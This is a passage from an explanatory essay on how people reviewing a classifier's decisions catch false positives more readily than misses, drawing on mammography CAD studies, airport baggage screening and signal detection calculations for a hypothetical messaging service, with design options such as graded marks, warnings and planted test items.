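Rarity matters even when people find plenty of targets. When Wolfe and colleagues mixed common and rare kinds of target in one task, people missed 11% of the common kind, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of the rarest. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that people missed more of whichever target was rarer, even though the overall target rate stayed the same. A general loss of alertness would have affected both targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared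 more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

A reviewer could therefore catch most of a classifier's common misses and still overlook nearly all of one unusual kind. If most missed messages are threats and a few are a new type of scam, the reviewer's overall catch rate could be good even if they noticed almost none of the scams.

### What happens when a classifier's errors are rare

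A classifier flags most of the targets, so targets are rarer among the items it leaves unflagged. On the messaging service, 2% of all messages are harmful, but only 0.5% of unflagged messages are. A reviewer who checks flagged messages, by contrast, keeps finding errors.

Signal detection theory shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers all mistakes equally bad. If a share p of the items are errors, the reviewer should object only when the evidence makes an error more likely than not. The best criterion is then

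c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

and the catch rate H follows from z(H) = d′/2 − c. The table applies this rule to a reviewer with a d′ of 2 for every task. The last row imagines a better classifier with a precision of 98%.

| What the reviewer is looking for | Share of items (p) | Best c | Errors caught | Correct items wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives among the flagged messages | 40% | 0.2 | 79% | 11% |
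| Misses among the unflagged messages | 0.5% | 2.6 | 5% | 0.01% |
| False positives, if precision were 98% | 2% | 1.9 | 17% | 0.2% |

The reviewer recognises both kinds of error equally well but catches 79% of the false positives and 5% of the misses. Real people do not adjust this far. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, they still found 70% of targets when only one picture in a hundred contained one. The best criterion also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If overlooking a harmful message were 194 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, the best criterion for unflagged messages would return to 0 and the reviewer would catch 84% of the misses.

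Rarity thus explains a gap between the two catch rates only when misses are rarer among unflagged items than false positives are among flagged ones. If both are rare, people should be poor at noticing either. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because most prevalence experiments made the target rare and involved no classifier. But in the Sandia experiments, the share of pictures with a T stayed the same, and people whose model made only misses or only false positives caught fewer of them when the model was more accurate.

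### Cancers without a mark

Marks can change a search even when targets are no rarer than before. Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is software that marks suspicious places on a medical image. Kunar tested it with students who had learned to recognise one type of breast cancer. Each session contained 1,000 mammograms, and the researcher had added a cancer to 100 of them. In those 100, a red box marked the cancer correctly in 60, a box was in the wrong place in 20, and there was no box in the other 20. A quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box.

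When the boxes appeared together with the image, students in the second experiment missed 6% of the correctly marked cancers. They missed 29% of cancers overall, which implies that they missed at least 40% of those without a correct mark. They missed the most when there was no box. A wrongly placed box may only seem less harmful than no box, since students did not have to locate the cancer and the wrong box may have led some to answer "present".

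These figures include the ordinary difficulty of finding a cancer. In earlier experiments, Kunar and colleagues found that people missed many more cancers when CAD failed to mark them than when people searched without CAD. Kunar attributes this to over-reliance on the marks, and cites supporting eye-tracking experiments by Drew and colleagues. Drew and colleagues also found that when people searched for a T among Ls, a wrong mark did more harm if targets were rare.

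People may search less of an image when they expect software to mark it later. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people first searched an image without marks, knowing that CAD would follow. These people looked at a smaller share of the image than people who had no CAD. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that they relied on the software to find whatever they had overlooked.

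Kunar's students nevertheless missed fewer cancers overall, 21% instead of 29%, when they had to answer both before and after seeing the boxes. Most of the improvement came from cancers with a box in the wrong place. For cancers with no box, the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The second look took about half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, so students probably did not search the image again, and they had no new reason to when no box appeared.

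A mark can also affect how people judge something they have already found. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when a box marked a different place. They had noticed the lump, so a more thorough search would not have helped. The same researchers saw this effect in some of their other experiments but not all.

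Relying too much on marks can lower both catch rates, because people accept wrong marks and overlook unmarked targets. In Kunar's experiments, boxes on healthy mammograms also led students to report more cancers that were not there. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), people searching large scenes found cued targets faster but often followed incorrect cues. They showed only a trend towards overlooking an important target that had no cue. The narrower search that Du-Crow and colleagues describe, by contrast, affects only misses, because a false positive always has a mark directing people to it.

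### Stopping after one finding

A flag may also make people feel that they have found what they were looking for. Radiologists have long known that a reader who finds one abnormality may overlook a second in the same image. They call this "satisfaction of search", and psychologists now often call it "subsequent search misses". Any flag, correct or not, could likewise make a reviewer overlook a false negative nearby. This would widen the gap between the two catch rates, but only where one item can contain several targets, such as a scan or a long document. It would not explain why a reviewer overlooks a harmful message with no flags.

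To show that finding one target makes people miss a second, researchers have to compare how often people find the second target when it appears alone and when they have already found another. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* made this comparison in two experiments and found no loss of accuracy in either, although one used the standard design for producing the effect. People instead tended to miss targets they knew only as a broad category. The effect is therefore less dependable than the low-prevalence effect, and a classifier's flag may not affect search the way a person's own discovery does.

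### Radiologists checking an AI's first reading

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) provides clinical evidence on both kinds of error. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. In this study, four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either another radiologist or a commercial AI system, and in both cases its findings appeared as boxes. The second reader could accept or dismiss each box and add others.

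The table combines AI and human first readers and counts each breast separately.

| First reader's decision | Changed by the second reader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 193 of 394 | 49% |
| Miss | 20 of 52 | 38% |
| Correct flag | 13 of 316 | 4% |
| Correct decision not to flag | 55 of 998 | 6% |

The second readers caught a larger share of the false positives than of the misses, but the difference of about 11 points could easily be chance, because there were only 52 misses and some were repeated readings of the same cancer. These figures give a d′ of about 1.7 for flagged breasts and 1.3 for unflagged ones, with a criterion of about 0.9 for both. The radiologists were equally reluctant to overrule either kind of decision, so a stricter standard for adding a finding does not explain the difference here.

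They rejected the AI's false positives more easily for some findings than for others. They corrected 63% of the flags on benign macrocalcifications (large calcium deposits), 46% of those on smaller benign deposits, and 21% of those on benign masses. Masses accounted for 72% of the cancers in the study, so a flag on a mass was probably harder to dismiss. They caught a smaller share of the false flags on masses than of misses overall, which shows how much the gap between the two errors can depend on the mix of cases.

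Radiologists were also more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. Comparing first decisions that were both right or both wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the first one. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this mainly to corrections of the AI's false positives. The same scepticism may also have led second readers to dismiss correct flags, since all 13 that they dismissed came from the AI. Telling second readers whether a person or the AI had read first raised their error-correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%, but these rates combine false positives and false negatives.

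The paper lists eight cancers that the AI missed. Seven were masses, and they were smaller on average than the other cancers. Sossavi and colleagues do not report separately how often second readers caught misses by the AI and misses by human first readers. They cite two studies from 2025 that found similar weaknesses. Van Winkel and colleagues found that AI tended to overlook very small cancers without calcium deposits. Woo and colleagues found that AI missed 14% of invasive cancers, mostly small tumours hidden by dense tissue. Experts could still identify some of these on review, so at least some were visible to a person who looked in the right place.

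Misses would probably be harder to find in routine screening than in this study. About 5% of the breasts that the first reader left unflagged contained a cancer, so second readers met misses fairly often. Sossavi and colleagues put the prevalence in ordinary screening at 0.6%. At that rate, and with the sensitivity and specificity they report for the AI alone, 1,000 breasts would yield about 283 false positives and one miss. The 38% catch rate for misses may therefore be too optimistic for routine screening.

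## Choosing what to mark, how strongly and when to show it

Designers can affect how many false positives and false negatives reviewers catch by changing which items are marked, how strong the mark looks and when it appears. They can also warn reviewers about wrong marks, or add items with known answers to the queue so that reviewers find something more often.

### Marking low-confidence items

Lowering the classifier's threshold is the most direct way to reduce misses. Some misses then become flags, which the reviewer only has to judge, not find. The table shows what happens if the messaging service also flags the 500 messages just below its threshold.

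| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 250 | 750 |
| Harmful messages among them | 150 | 185 |
| Precision | 60% | 25% |
| Recall | 75% | 92.5% |
| Time to read every flagged message | 42 minutes | 125 minutes |

The reviewer reads for 83 more minutes and sees 35 more harmful messages. Lowering the threshold further would help much less, because reaching each of the 15 remaining misses would take about 1.7 hours of reading.

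Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what happens to the extra flags. Suppose it adds G flags on harmful messages and B flags on harmless ones, and the reviewer confirms a share t of the first kind and, wrongly, a share a of the second. Let M be the harm done by a harmful message that gets through, W the harm done by deleting a harmless one, and R the cost of reading one message. Lowering the threshold then pays when

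tGM > aBW + (G + B)R

For the service, G is 35 and B is 465. If it deleted every flagged message without review, t and a would both be 1 and R would be 0, so a harmful message would have to do more than 13 times as much harm as a wrongful deletion for this to be worthwhile. If a reviewer confirmed 90% of the correct flags and only 10% of the wrong ones, that ratio would fall to about 1.5, and the reviewer would spend 2.6 minutes reading for each harmful message removed. The trade is therefore good when reviewers can easily reject false positives. It is worse for people such as the Sandia novices, who often accepted wrong marks on photographs of structures they did not recognise.

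Computer-aided detection systems for mammograms can reach very high sensitivity but then make many false marks, as Azavedo and colleagues (2012) note in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a system set to detect about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications made an average of 2.5 false marks per set of four films. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,500 false marks, although fewer than ten of the women would typically have cancer.

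Radiologists can still benefit from such a system. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. The share of women called back for more tests rose only from 6.5% to 7.7%, while the number of cancers found rose by 19.5%. The radiologists detected 41 of 49 lesions and the software marked 40, so they apparently found the other eight because of the marks.

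By contrast, *The message matters* cites a large comparison by Lehman and colleagues in which CAD did not improve screening. This may be because readers who reject nearly every mark also reject some correct ones. Ridley's *Classification offers help for dismissed true-positive CAD marks* reports that the radiologist Shalom Buchbinder argued in a 2005 conference talk that readers would dismiss fewer correct marks if they could see the software's rating of how suspicious each one was.

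### Graded marks

Buchbinder suggests a graded mark. The messaging service could put a strong mark on its original 250 flags, 60% of which are right, and a weak one on the 500 new flags, 7% of which are right.

The next table applies the previous section's rule for the best criterion. The reviewer has a d′ of 2, knows how often each kind of mark is right, and removes a message only if it is more likely to be harmful than not.

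| Mark on the 500 near-threshold messages | Harmful ones removed, out of 35 | Other flagged harmful messages removed, out of 150 | Harmless messages wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 133 | 21 |
| Weak mark | 13 | 133 | 26 |
| Same mark as the other flags | 23 | 101 | 34 |

Using the same mark for everything leads the reviewer to catch the most former misses but remove the fewest harmful messages overall. The reviewer can't tell a flag that is 60% likely to be right from one that is 7% likely, so they doubt all of them and let through 32 harmful messages they would otherwise have removed. With graded marks, they remove the most harmful messages, 146 compared with 124 for uniform marks and 135 for the other option. But they also take a weak mark as a sign that a message is probably harmless, so they remove only 13 of the 35 former misses, compared with 23 under uniform marks.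 Real reviewers adjust their standards less than they would under this rule, so these differences would probably be smaller in practice.

A graded mark can vary in size, colour or brightness, or show a number. The mammography system with 2.5 false marks per case drew a larger symbol where cancer was more likely. Graded marks can work better than all-or-nothing ones in laboratory searches, but people do not seem to use confidence values precisely. Another Sandia study, *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making* by Jones, Trumbo and colleagues, compared accurate, random, overconfident and underconfident confidence values with no values. Random values probably harmed performance. The other kinds probably kept people accurate over time better than no values did, but accurate values helped no more than overconfident or underconfident ones.

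This may be because people mainly use confidence values to compare items with each other, and a classifier that is always too confident can still rank its detections correctly. If people do use them this way, designers should worry more about whether stronger marks are right more often than about whether detections marked "80%" are right exactly 80% of the time. However, these results concern overall accuracy. They do not show that confidence values help people find misses, which have no mark and therefore no confidence value to read.

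### The wording of a mark

Designers also have to decide how to word a mark and whether to say anything about unflagged items. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested this by replacing the boxes on mammograms with a written message beside the image. They showed 152 volunteers without medical training 300 images each, 30 of which contained a cancer. The message correctly indicated a cancer in 20 of those 30 images and wrongly indicated one in 90 of the 270 healthy images.

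On some images, some people saw the message "Cancer Present" and others saw "Cancer Likely". On the remaining images, some saw no message and others saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". People missed the fewest cancers when the message was "Cancer Present" and the remaining images had no message. The four displays did not differ significantly in how often people reported a cancer in a healthy image.

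The evidence for showing no message on unflagged images is stronger than the evidence for definite wording. People missed significantly more cancers when every image carried a message (p = 0.007), whereas the difference between "present" and "likely" was not significant overall (p = 0.19). People who saw "Cancer Likely" on some images and nothing on the rest missed a larger share of the cancers with a message than of those without one, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

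These results are evidence against labelling unflagged messages "harmless", an idea that Tweney's number puzzle seemed to support. The label might still be useful if the interface asked reviewers to test it, but on its own it may just reassure them. The results are weaker evidence about graded marks, because "Likely" appeared on every flagged image in its group and so didn't help people tell strong candidates from weak ones.

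### Judging first, or asking for the marks

Designers can delay the marks instead of changing them. If reviewers search an image before any boxes appear, the boxes cannot draw their attention during that search. The United States Food and Drug Administration requires this order for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography.

Kunar's second experiment, described in the previous section, only partly supports the rule. Students who judged first missed fewer cancers overall and reported cancers in healthy images about as often as when the boxes appeared at once. But they missed more of the correctly marked cancers, 11% instead of 6%, and judging first did not clearly help with the cancers that had no box.

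Part of the overall gain may not be real, because it came from images where the box was in the wrong place. Someone who overlooked the cancer but changed their answer to "present" after seeing a box on healthy tissue would count as having found it. In a clinic, the patient might be called back, but doctors could examine the wrong spot first. Kunar suggests asking people in future experiments to mark where they think the cancer is.

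Kunar thinks students missed more of the correctly marked cancers because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer. She proposes making sure that readers consider every mark that appears after the first reading, and perhaps sending some of these cases to another reader. An interface could get reviewers to consider these marks by asking for a separate decision on each one that conflicts with their first judgement.

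In her first experiment, students instead answered first and could then choose to see the boxes. They asked for them on only 34% of the images, and no more often on images with a cancer than on those without.

| | Cancers missed | Cancers reported in healthy images |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes shown at once | 26% | 30% |
| Boxes on request | 32% | 17% |

Students missed more cancers but made fewer false reports when they had to request boxes than when boxes appeared automatically. The extra misses were mainly cancers that a box would have marked correctly, and students had often not asked to see it. Misses did not differ significantly for cancers with no box. When students did ask for a box, they missed about as many cancers as when boxes appeared automatically, and they were more likely to accept a wrong box on a healthy image.

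Earlier studies were more favourable to marks on request. Kunar cites a study by Hupse and colleagues in which readers detected masses better with marks on request than with automatic marks. However, cancers were common in that study, and readers saw some mammograms more than once. Drew and colleagues found that showing marks on request reduced the harm from incorrect marks, but they gave participants points for good results, which may have encouraged participants to look at the marks more often. If people rarely request the marks, the software cannot serve as a second reader.

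Both designs require the reviewer to look at every item without help, which is possible with a single scan or a short document. For the messaging service, the reviewer would have to read all 10,000 messages, so judging first makes sense there only for an occasional sample.

### Warning reviewers about wrong marks

A warning is easy to add. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested two strengths of warning on people without medical training who searched mammograms with CAD boxes. Each of the three experiments had 40 participants, half of whom read a message praising the boxes and half of whom read a warning.

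The mild warning said that the boxes were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. It had no significant effect on any kind of error. The strong warning said that people relied on the boxes instead of searching properly and that the boxes were often wrong. It told people to ignore the boxes.

| | Strong warning, cancer in 50% of images | Strong warning, cancer in 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
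| Cancers reported because of a wrong box on a healthy image | Fewer (p = 0.03) | Fewer (p = 0.005) |
| Cancers missed when the box was in the wrong place | Fewer (p = 0.04) | No significant change |
| Cancers missed when there was no box | No significant change | No significant change |
| Cancers missed when the box was correct | No significant change | No significant change |

The strong warning helped people catch false positives but did not help them find cancers that the software had left unmarked. If the same happens in other tasks, a warning could improve the reviewer's work but still widen the gap between the two catch rates. In the Sandia result, by contrast, stressing the pictures without a target did help people find unmarked targets. The Sandia instruction directed people to where the misses were, while Kunar and Watson's warning was mostly about the boxes.

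Response times also suggest that the warning did not make people search longer. When half of the images contained a cancer, people who read the strong warning took an average of 1.6 seconds per image, and people who read the praise took 1.7 seconds. Both groups had ten seconds available.

The experiments had no group with neutral instructions. In the second and third experiments, the comparison group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and that participants should use them. Some of the difference may therefore come from the praise increasing people's trust in the boxes, and adding a warning to an ordinary interface might have a smaller effect. Even so, the results are a good reason not to oversell a classifier to the people who check it.

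People told to ignore the marks could not fully do so, so the marks could still help. They missed fewer cancers when a box was correct, though they also accepted some wrong boxes. The warning was justified, because when one image in ten contained a cancer, 245 of the 305 boxes that each person saw were wrong.

### Planting known items in the queue

Unlike these designs, planted items make it less rare for a reviewer to find a miss. Many airports use threat image projection, a system that adds stored pictures of bombs, guns and knives to X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three reasons for using it: targets become more common, screeners get frequent feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and the airport can measure how well screeners detect threats.

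The messaging service could do the same when a reviewer reads 500 random unflagged messages. On average, two or three of these are harmful messages that the classifier missed. Adding 50 harmful messages from the past would raise the harmful share from 0.5% to almost 10%. By the rule used above, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 would then catch about 45% of the harmful messages instead of 5%, and would wrongly object to about eight harmless ones instead of almost none. Wolfe and colleagues' search experiment suggests a smaller gain, since making rare targets ten times as common only about halved the share that people missed.

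Planted items can also be used to estimate how much the reviewer overlooks, which otherwise requires a second reading of the whole sample. Suppose the reviewer finds three real misses and 30 of the 50 planted messages. At that 60% catch rate, the sample probably contained about five real misses, and the service's estimate of recall would fall from 72% to 61%. With only 50 planted messages, the catch rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%.

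This correction works only if planted items are as hard to notice as real misses. If the service plants messages that its classifier previously flagged, they will probably be more obvious than the ones the classifier missed. A reviewer might find 45 of the 50 planted messages but only 60% of the real misses. The service would then estimate recall at 70%, when the better estimate is 61%. It would do better to plant earlier misses, preferably ones it found by random sampling.

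Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted items. A projected gun might have unnaturally sharp edges or lie at an impossible angle, and a planted message might have an old date or mention last year's news. People who notice such signs can search for them instead of for real threats. Feedback makes the signs easier to learn by telling reviewers which items were planted. In the example, about 95% of the harmful messages in the sample are planted, so reviewers might also come to treat every harmful message they find as a test. The service can reduce these risks by using each planted message only once, matching its date and format to the rest of the queue, and checking whether reviewers can pick out the planted messages when asked.

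A gentler alternative is a short practice run, with frequent targets and immediate feedback, before the real work begins. This keeps planted items out of the real queue, and reviewers may carry over some of their readiness to report a target. But they could also become too ready to report one. If half of the practice messages were harmful, the best criterion would be 0. A reviewer who kept that criterion for all 9,750 unflagged messages would catch 42 of the 50 misses but also object to about 1,540 harmless messages. Targets in the practice run should therefore be more common than in the real queue but less common than harmless items, and the service would need to measure how long the effect lasts.

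### Highlights that explain a flag

Some interfaces show why the classifier flagged an item, usually by highlighting the words or sentences that influenced it most. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021), in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, tested this with 200 Mechanical Turk workers. Each person read 40 film plots that a classifier had assigned to two or three genres, and decided whether all the genres were right. The genres were all right for half of the films.

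Everyone used four versions of the interface for ten films each. The percentages below follow from the averages that Qu and colleagues report.

| Shown with the plot | False positives caught | Correct results wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 19% |
| Confidence values | 33% | 18% |
| Highlighted sentences | 41% | 20% |
| Both | 41% | 17% |

Only the version with both features was significantly more accurate than the plain one. People took about 45 seconds per film in every version. Highlights could make the classifier's mistakes obvious. In one plot, the sentence that counted most towards "crime" described an insurance agent, probably because the classifier had learned to associate the word "agent" with crime films. Even with both features, people accepted 59% of the false positives.

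The highlights could not help with misses because people saw only films that the classifier had put in the chosen genres. The method also gives a sentence no highlight if the classifier rates it as more likely to count against the genre than for it. A message that the service's classifier wrongly labels harmless might therefore have few highlights or none. To explain a near miss, the interface would have to show weaker evidence of harm, which is much like lowering the threshold.

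Highlights may even cause people to overlook things within a flagged item. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, gave the same two features to 30 people, mostly graduate students, who judged whether medical articles belonged to a topic. By the reported averages, people caught 55% of the false positives with the features and 52% without them, and none of the performance measures differed significantly. With the features, they took longer, 120 seconds per article instead of 105, and felt more confident.

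Interviews suggested two reasons why the features did not help more. Some people read only the highlighted sentences, and a few seem to have thought a confidence value near 50% meant the system was fairly sure, when it meant the system was very unsure. Qu and colleagues also cite an experiment on toxic comments in which people made mistakes because they ignored relevant text that was not highlighted.

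A highlight could instead point to what people tend to overlook. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) proposes this for AI-edited pictures. Deng recorded where 59 people looked while judging whether pictures had been altered, and trained a model to imitate their eye movements. The model predicted fairly well which edits would attract attention, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. An interface could use such predictions to highlight the region that viewers are most likely to miss, but Deng has not tested this with users.

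His own data suggest that directing people's eyes may not be enough. People looked at the edited region in 81% of the trials with an altered picture, but recognised the picture as altered in only about half of them. They were more likely to miss an edit they had looked at if it fitted the scene, such as a cat in place of a dog. The model also needs the edit's location. A classifier that has missed a tumour cannot supply its location, so an interface for radiologists would have to highlight the parts of a scan that people usually neglect, whether or not anything is there.
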